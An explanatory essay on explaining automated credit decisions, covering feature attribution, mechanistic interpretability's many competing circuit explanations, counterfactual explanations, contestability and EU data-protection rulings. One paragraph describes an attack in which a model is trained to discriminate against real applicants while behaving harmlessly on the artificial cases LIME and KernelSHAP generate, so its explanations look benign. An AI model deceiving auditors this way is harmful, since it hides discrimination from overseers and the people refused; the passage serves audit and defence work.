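Disagreement between two attribution methods doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it is informative only if the methods were set up to calculate the same quantity. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same inputs, then that both use the same reference cases and fill in absent inputs in the same way. After that, they recommend measuring each method's approximation error and treating any remaining disagreement as substantive.

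By this test, the two columns of the loan example don't conflict. But a calculation can still be wrong. With 100 randomly chosen reference cases, Merrick and Taly got an attribution of −10 for the hour in the bicycle model, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The −10 was a sampling error that no choice of question would justify.

Sarpong and Commey also say that reading an attribution as the effect of a change is a failure of interpretation. That is accurate about the mathematics but a little too lenient on the people who use and promote the methods. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. If experts make this mistake, a bank can't expect applicants to avoid it.

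### What the bank would have to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers. An applicant doesn't need all of it, but the attribution answers no definite question unless the bank states at least the following:

- **The output.** The attributions above explain the score. If they explained the decision instead, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the missed payment would account for two thirds of the difference from the first reference applicant, and no longer for half.
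- **The inputs.** The applicant needs the values the bank used and any grouping of them.
- **The reference.** This can be one person or a group, such as all accepted applicants, and the bank should give its score or average score.
- **The treatment of absent inputs.** The removal firm's model shows that this can decide whether an input the model ignores appears among the reasons.
- **The margin of error.** The bank needs to report one if it estimated the attributions from a sample.

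For the loan formula, one sentence would be enough: "You scored 2 points lower than an applicant with an income of €50,000, debts of €5,000 and no missed payments; your missed payment accounts for 1 point, and your income and debt for half a point each." Because the formula has no interactions, the bank needn't explain how it averaged over orders.

The bank could still choose a convenient comparison. If the reference applicant also has one missed payment, the applicant's missed payment gets an attribution of 0 and is left out of the reasons. The same happens to any input that has the same value in the reference. Merrick and Taly would let the person who receives the explanation choose the reference, which stops the bank from choosing a convenient one but requires it to answer more than one question. A fixed rule, such as always comparing refused applicants with accepted ones, would be less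 work and would at least stop the bank from picking a new reference for each letter.

Disclosure doesn't protect against a model built to deceive. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and KernelSHAP that exploits the unrealistic cases these methods create. The attacker trains a model to discriminate against real people but not in the unrealistic cases, so the attributions look harmless. An outside auditor would have to test the model on realistic cases to detect this.

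## Small neural networks that fit several mechanistic explanations

Unlike attribution methods, which score a network's inputs, mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps between input and output. Researchers try to recover an algorithm that people can understand, which is the kind of explanation that the philosophers' mechanistic account describes. In experiments on very small networks, they have found thousands of explanations that pass the same tests. Finding one such algorithm therefore may not settle which of several conflicting reasons for a decision was the real one.

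### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers look for features, circuits and algorithms. A feature is a property of the input that the network's internal activity represents, such as a right angle in a picture. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work looked for features in individual neurons, the network's simple units. A feature can also correspond to a pattern of activity across many neurons, so researchers now look for these patterns too.

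A circuit is a set of neurons and connections in a network that carries out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that features describe a network's activity only in isolation, whereas much of its behaviour comes from components that interact across layers. The circuit's algorithm is a description of what it does. For example, a network might recognize rectangles by detecting edges, then right angles, and then checking that there are four.

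Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. In one test, they remove everything outside the circuit and check whether the output stays the same. In another, called an interchange intervention, they copy internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a tiny network that produces the same scores. One neuron holds the points for income, another the deduction for debt and a third the deduction for missed payments. For the refused applicant, the neurons hold 2, 1 and 1, so the score is 0. For a second person, with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, they hold 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the score is 2. A researcher proposes that the network adds up the deductions, then subtracts the total from the income points. If so, copying the second person's deductions into the applicant's run should produce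 a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and it does.

The same network also passes the test for a different algorithm:

| Proposed algorithm | Intermediate value, applicant | Intermediate value, other person | Applicant's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two deductions, then subtract the total from the income points | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Subtract the debt deduction from the income points, then subtract missed payments | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

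For the second algorithm, the researcher copies the neurons for income and debt, and the network again returns the predicted score.

### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the explanations it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the trained network, so for the bank it would cover the score but not the threshold of 1 or a clerk who can overrule the result. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network, not convenient fictions that help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps, so a correlation or a statement of the network's purpose is not enough. An explanation is falsifiable if a test could show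 it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The two loan algorithms produce the same score for any given applicant, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. Explanatory faithfulness is meant to distinguish them by comparing their steps with the network's activity.

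This requires something inside the network for the steps to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "ur-explanation", an idealized account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They say in a footnote that they argue for its uniqueness, but the cross-reference to that argument is broken in the published version. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it, so even if the ur-explanation is unique, there may not be a single best explanation.

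### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's own criteria pick out a single explanation. They used networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A bank could use this rule to flag an application when only one of two sources, the applicant's form and the credit register, lists a debt. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one source lists a debt and that they don't both do so. Another is to check whether only the form lists a debt, then whether only the register does, and to flag the application in either case.

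The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed exclusive-or (XOR) perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. Each of the 85 circuits had 536 such readings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

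They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 mappings from intermediate values to neurons for which every interchange intervention had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had such mappings, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that used most of the network.

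Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. But partial searches suggest that several explanations can fit language models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that differed in structure but performed the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in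 three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If credit models behave the same way, decisions about borderline applicants would have the most competing explanations, and those applicants may have the most reason to ask for one.

### Why an unrestricted mapping proves too much

The search that starts with algorithms relies on causal abstraction. On this definition, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping makes interventions on the two have matching effects. Write τ for the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's, and ω for the mapping between interventions. Then, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

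τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Inference equivariance compares two routes from an input to an answer, while causal abstraction also tests the steps in between by comparing two routes from an intervention to its result.

In the loan network, the mapping for the first algorithm simply adds the values of two neurons, but the definition also permits far more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers interventions that use values the inputs can actually produce, and it makes five assumptions:

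- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after an intervention, and select a pattern of activity that makes the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The algorithm may then exist only in the mapping, while the network computes something else.

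Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two friends gave the other something, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm used the order of the names. A flexible, non-linear mapping matched the model to this algorithm almost perfectly, even when the model's weights were still random and it could not do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

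However, the mapping did badly when the test sentences contained names missing from its training data, which suggests that it had memorized particular names. In another experiment, on a small network that compared pairs of objects, one algorithm never got much above 50% accuracy with any mapping. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but researchers may fail to find it, and a mapping they do find may not work on new cases.

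### Restricting the mapping

One response is to permit only simple mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines implementation so that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings are permitted. Researchers often choose linear mappings, which can rotate or stretch patterns of activity but can't bend them. In one earlier experiment, a rotation was enough to reveal an algorithm for comparing pairs of objects.

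Geiger and colleagues accept even a complicated mapping as implementation in a minimal sense if it passes the test, since it then lets people, at least in principle, control the network's output through the algorithm's variables. But they doubt that such a mapping always explains much. For example, suppose someone sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair and then compares the two results. Now take a circuit that stores only the result for the first pair and the final answer. The result for the second pair follows from these two, so under a permissive mapping the circuit implements the algorithm, even though no part of the circuit stores that result.

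Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces by making all three comparisons should also succeed with arrows. By this standard, a mapping that fails on unfamiliar names is a poor explanation of a language model, even if it fits the original sentences well. This is a better test than simplicity alone because it gives a reason to prefer one mapping to another.

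*Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear mappings can also mislead, by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible mappings made such errors more likely. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But a linear search can miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a non-linear form.

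### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to non-uniqueness by testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying that interpretation. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure creates variants of each network by changing parts outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. If it doesn't, the procedure counts the interpretations as equivalent.

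They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of their hand-written programs sorted the list first, and two relied on counting. They generated 100 networks from each program. Similarity, measured from 0 to 1, was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. On the task with two names, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families.

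This could save researchers from analysing a large model if a small one works the same way. But someone must first identify the circuit, and the method compares internal activity linearly, so researchers must still decide which mappings to trust. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of description. A bank could use their method to show that two of its models work alike, but a refused applicant would not learn from this how either model works.

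### Claiming only what an intervention shows

A third response keeps the definitions and weakens the claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims about a single case. If a pattern of activity appears whenever a chatbot refuses a request, researchers have found a correlation. If changing the pattern makes refusals more common, they have shown the effect of an intervention. The claim that the change would have produced a refusal in one particular conversation is counterfactual and needs further evidence.

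Researchers who change a circuit and see the behaviour change often call that circuit "the mechanism". Joshi and colleagues object that such a result shows at most that the intervention is sufficient to alter the behaviour on average. It doesn't show that the behaviour depends on that circuit, since another might take over, or that the circuit is unique. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This finding concerns wording more than errors, because they judged the strength of claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely.

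Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a bank whose network always gives the same output for the same input, because the bank can change one thing inside the network, rerun the applicant's case, and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. But Joshi and colleagues are right that such a claim is clear only if the bank says what it keeps fixed.

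### One calculation, several summaries

Anyone with the weights and an input can list every operation a network performs, and there is only one such list. These results concern only the shorter accounts that people can follow, which are not unique. In the loan network, both algorithms correctly describe the same three-term calculation and differ only in which terms they group together, so an engineer who knows all three terms doesn't need to choose between the algorithms.

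Some of the 45,000 explanations of the exclusive-or network may be compatible with each other. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But if a network contains two circuits that can each compute the function, both are sufficient, and the explanations conflict only if someone calls one of them the circuit responsible.

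Stating a purpose can settle which summary to use. For example, an engineer who wants to change the penalty for missed payments needs the loan algorithm that keeps missed payments separate from debt, not the one that merges them. The level of description matters too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

Specifying a purpose and a level does not always narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues specified both, seeking to explain one input-output behaviour in terms of logic gates, and still found thousands of explanations. A more demanding purpose, such as predicting how the network will behave after further training, might eliminate many of them. If two explanations agree on every prediction that matters for the purpose, either will do. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and note that classical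 mechanics has two formulations with different basic concepts but identical predictions. An explanation can still be true, but passing the current tests does not show that it is the only one.

### What a refused applicant could learn

A mechanistic explanation could reveal things to an applicant that a list of inputs can't. Suppose the bank's network never receives an applicant's nationality but has learned a feature that tracks it from address and employment history. If removing that feature turns the refusal into an approval, the applicant has evidence of discrimination. An expert would have to check that the edit removed nothing else, but the finding wouldn't require the network to have only one valid circuit.

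It is harder to support a general statement of how the system reached its decision. The European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether circuits could provide a reliable basis for such statements. Using the two-name task and the smallest GPT-2 model, Mahale varied seven choices analysts make when searching for a circuit, such as how to switch components off and how to measure the effect, and took all the options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement.

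Of all pairs of analyses, 73.2% disagreed on the statement meant for the people who oversee a system. The most common version attributed the behaviour mainly to the network's early layers, and the next most common to its late layers. The simplest statement for an affected person had only two possible versions, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed. The more common version came up in 73% of analyses, below the 80% that Mahale had set in advance as the loosest acceptable standard. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they carried some information. The study covers one old model and one task. A bank could reduce the disagreement by fixing its method beforehand, but fixing the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's effect, still left 59.4% of pairs disagreeing on the statement for overseers.

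A bank that uses circuits to explain a refusal should therefore tell the applicant which change it made inside the network and how the decision changed, and should not present one circuit as the reason for the refusal. Even a perfect account of the network would leave out the approval threshold, which the bank chose, and any errors in the applicant's file.

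## Counterfactual explanations for changing or contesting a decision

A bank can explain a refusal without describing its model by telling the applicant what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in general. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This answers a what-if question of the kind Woodward's account relies on, and it reveals very little about the model.

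Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better result in future. Counterfactuals have since become the usual way to advise people on their next application, but they provide much weaker grounds for contesting a decision already made.

### Finding the closest approval

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, unlike in training, and adjust the applicant's data instead. They look for altered data x′ that minimise

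λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's real data and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving away from the real data. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance d has to put euros and missed payments on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a first choice,

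d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which measures how much people in the data typically differ on that input. A large change in income therefore counts as small if incomes vary widely. This distance also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

In the loan example, any one of three changes would bring the score to exactly 1: an income of 60, no debt, or no missed payments. Suppose two banks use the same formula but have different past applicants. The median absolute deviation at the first bank is 25 for income and 5 for debt. At the second, it is 10 for income and 20 for debt. For missed payments, it is 1 at both banks.

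| Change | Distance at the first bank | Distance at the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 60 | 20/25 = 0.8 | 20/10 = 2 |
| Debt from 10 to 0 | 10/5 = 2 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |

The first bank would tell the applicant to earn €20,000 more, and the second would tell the same applicant to pay off €10,000 of debt. Both statements are true. A bank may even have to make up part of the scale, because if more than half of its past applicants never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

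These distances don't measure what matters to the applicant. Someone with savings could pay off the debt quickly, while someone about to change jobs might prefer to know what income they would need. Choosing one counterfactual is therefore a value judgement about what the bank can reasonably ask of a person and what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues partly accept this, saying that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one and that the choice of distance should depend on the case.

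Their experiments show how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. With a simple distance that ignored the inputs' different scales, one student with a low prediction had to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the distance above, the same student could keep the 2.7 and raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

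For the Black students in the examples, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race played no part, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the data.

### What the advice takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identified four assumptions behind such advice. One is that changing an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the bank also counts years in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets that number, and the bank may refuse again even though the applicant has reached the recommended income. An applicant who waits for a pay rise improves on both inputs and may need less than the recommended income.

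Another assumption is that the data can supply a common scale, but the two banks above make this doubtful. Barocas and colleagues think it would make more sense to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it takes the applicant. But these amounts differ from person to person.

The advice also doesn't account for the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who plans to change jobs for better health insurance shouldn't stay in their current job just to improve a credit application. And because the letter mentions only a few inputs, the applicant may unknowingly worsen one it leaves out.

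The last assumption is that the model stays the same, that increasing an input always moves the result in the same direction, and that the model gives only yes-or-no answers. But lenders retrain their models. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so an applicant could overshoot the target by staying too long. Lenders also set interest rates, and advice on qualifying for an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues to treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even if it had since changed the model. This would protect the applicant, but at the lender's expense if it had changed the model because the old one was wrong.

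Barocas and colleagues also point out a paradox. The explanation is supposed to increase the applicant's autonomy, but the bank decides which change to recommend. To choose well, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. The bank could also choose in its own interest, for example by explaining how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most.

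Offering many counterfactuals would give the applicant more choice but reveal more of the model. In the loan example, anyone who knows that the approval rule is linear could work out the whole rule from the three changes in the table, because three points determine a plane.

### Recourse and contestability

Recourse is a decision subject's ability to change their circumstances to get a better decision later. Contestability is the ability to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision suspects an error, which the operator may prefer to hide.

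Changing a decision and contesting it require different counterfactuals. An applicant cannot act on advice to be younger or of another race, but a counterfactual that changes only race could be evidence of discrimination. Similarly, telling applicants that they would have been approved without a missed payment does not help them change the decision, because they cannot go back and pay on time. But if the record is wrong and they did pay on time, that entry is the one they most need to know about to contest the decision.

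Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is strong enough to trigger a review from evidence that is strong enough to overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person has the first kind. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for the second kind, and begin by defining a correct decision in two ways:

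| Decision | The bank approves if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | The applicant will repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | Given the applicant's true data x, the true probability of repayment is above the bank's threshold τ |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate, based on the data x̃ in the bank's file, is above the threshold |

Nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the bank has to accept some risk, and τ represents how much. An applicant can contest a decision that differs from either of the correct ones. If the applicant can prove the difference, then by its own standards the bank should reverse the decision.

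These definitions deliberately exclude complaints about the standards themselves, such as how heavily the formula penalises a missed payment. A counterfactual doesn't help much with such complaints either, because it gives no reason for the rule. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need the system's rationale to judge whether a decision is acceptable and to choose the right way to contest it.

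### Errors somewhere nearby

Many researchers hoped that people could find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example in which this seems to work. They trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German borrowers. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking to borrow 38 more shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval, so the model must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

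They chose this case because it had the closest counterfactual of all the refusals. They had also let the tree grow without limit. The tree classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example therefore shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A simpler model shows why such conflicts don't prove that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose there is one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x if x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. Freiesleben and colleagues use this model to test three kinds of explanation:

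- **Counterfactuals.** The model gives an applicant at 0.2 an estimate of 0.4 and refuses. At 0.26, the estimate is 0.52 and the model approves. The first applicant can object that someone almost identical would get the loan, but the error is the approval at 0.26. The refusal is correct.
- **LIME.** For an applicant at 0.6, LIME's local approximation shows the estimate falling as x rises, although the true probability rises. The estimate of 0.8 is too high, but the approval is correct.
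- **Anchors.** This method looks for a condition under which nearby cases almost always get the same decision. For an applicant at 0.55, it could be that x lies between 0.25 and 0.75, where the model approves. That conflicts with the sound rule that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5. The model is wrong about someone at 0.49, but right about this applicant.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, if a counterfactual or an anchor conflicts with a person's common-sense expectation, some nearby decision is wrong. A conflict with LIME shows only that some nearby estimate is wrong. Both conclusions hold only if the expectation is correct. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so such a conflict isn't enough to overturn a decision, but it might be enough to trigger a review, as in the case of the applicant who should have asked for 38 more. On this point,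 the two 2026 papers differ mainly in the standard of evidence they apply.

### A missed payment recorded by mistake

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: wrong data, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model didn't use. Wrong data is the clearest case. Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's missed payment by mistake. With the correct entry, the score is 1, and the bank's own rule requires approval. Neither bank's letter would have revealed this, because removing the missed payment was not the closest change at either bank. The applicant might have spent years trying to earn €20,000 more when the file only needed correcting. A letter that mentioned the missed payment would have exposed the error at once, but the program that selects counterfactuals can't detect which entry is false.

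Huang and Grote make the same point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. This works well for a short file, but Wachter and colleagues had in mind companies that may hold tens of thousands of entries about a person. In those cases, a counterfactual can at least suggest which entries to check first.

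Freiesleben and colleagues would also give people what-if access, which lets them try a limited number of other inputs on the model. Entering a corrected value shows whether an error affected the decision. The applicant could correct the missed payments to zero and see an approval. If the applicant's debt were 15, the same correction would raise the score only from −0.5 to 0.5, and the refusal would stand.

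The applicant must still prove that the payment arrived on time, perhaps with a bank statement. The argument for reversal also assumes that the model is correct, but a bank that uses the model for everyone else can hardly deny this. Reversal would be right even if the applicant later defaulted, because the applicant's true data met the bank's rule for approval.

### Disagreeing models and new facts

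Several models can fit the same data equally well and still disagree about one person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

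Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report this figure, using models chosen at random and without regard to the applicant's data. The figure is useful, but it is a weaker reason to reverse a refusal than they suggest. The 30% measures the risk the bank took by relying on one model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If the refusal is correct, the 70 models that refuse are right, and the bank happened to pick one of them. Agreement among all 100 models would also prove little, since they could share a mistake. Still, a large split seems a good reason for a person to review the case.

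The remaining kind of evidence is facts the model didn't use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software might show earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

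The proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and every applicant appears to have an 85% chance. The bank approves them all and is wrong in 15% of cases. New evidence then shows that half have a 75% chance and half have 95%. The bank now refuses the 75% group, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong in 40% of all cases.

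The new evidence still helps the bank by its own standard, because an 80% threshold implies that a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer. The principle holds if we weigh errors by how bad they are instead of just counting them. But an applicant can't assume that more evidence will make the bank refuse fewer people who would have repaid.

The bank rarely has a model that can process the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a member of staff that it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that this shifts the burden of explanation to the applicant.

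### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals against several kinds of failure, including discrimination. One example is Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and did badly on employers' personality tests when he applied for low-skill service jobs. To show discrimination, he needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also needed evidence that his illness had lowered the result and didn't affect his work. Earlier job reports could help provide that evidence. A counterfactual might be enough by itself to show discrimination if changing only an applicant's race would have led to an interview.

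Such a counterfactual can be evidence against the decision itself, not just against a nearby one. This doesn't contradict the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues, because they concern whether a prediction was right, whereas Behm's complaint was about which facts an employer may use.

Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if it isn't the closest. But finding the right one can take many attempts. For example, a model might reject a non-white woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

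Another of their cases concerns a model that is accurate in general but wrong about one person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron. Learning that the prediction depends on his diet helps him contest it only if he knows enough medicine to see why it is wrong. In the terms used by Freiesleben and colleagues, his diagnosis is a relevant fact that the model didn't consider.

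A single counterfactual chosen by the operator is unlikely to help in such cases, so Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help them decide what to ask. The operator could then no longer pick a convenient counterfactual. The number of questions is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote don't say how many questions people should get or how much cost is acceptable.

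The false missed payment suggests that applicants should see their file first. An applicant who has seen the entry needs only one question to find out whether it changed the decision. Without the file, the applicant could use up every question on income and debt.

### Explanations and the decision to appeal

A right to contest a decision benefits people only if they use it, and explanations may make them less likely to do so. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

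On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust averaged 2.72 and 3.60. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attributed 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust to participants' feeling that the court respected them.

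The rulings were imagined and the responses were stated intentions, so real litigants might behave differently. Little other evidence exists. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

It is also unclear whether fewer appeals would be a good result. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) value contesting a decision both because it corrects errors and because it respects the dignity of the people involved. An explanation could make people feel respected while discouraging them from challenging a mistake. Researchers could test this by planting an error in half of the imagined rulings and checking whether explanations reduce appeals only against the rulings without one.

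## What European courts required of Dun &amp; Bradstreet and SCHUFA

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 on what such an explanation must contain. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four similar cases about SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau.

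These cases depend on two articles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions a company makes solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives people access to their data and, at least for decisions of this type, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

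### The refused phone contract

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient.

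The phrase "equal weighting" means little without the scale of the inputs. If the bank in the loan example multiplied both debt and missed payments by 0.1, a missed payment would count against an applicant as much as €1,000 of debt. If the bank first converted both inputs to a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase would describe a very different model.

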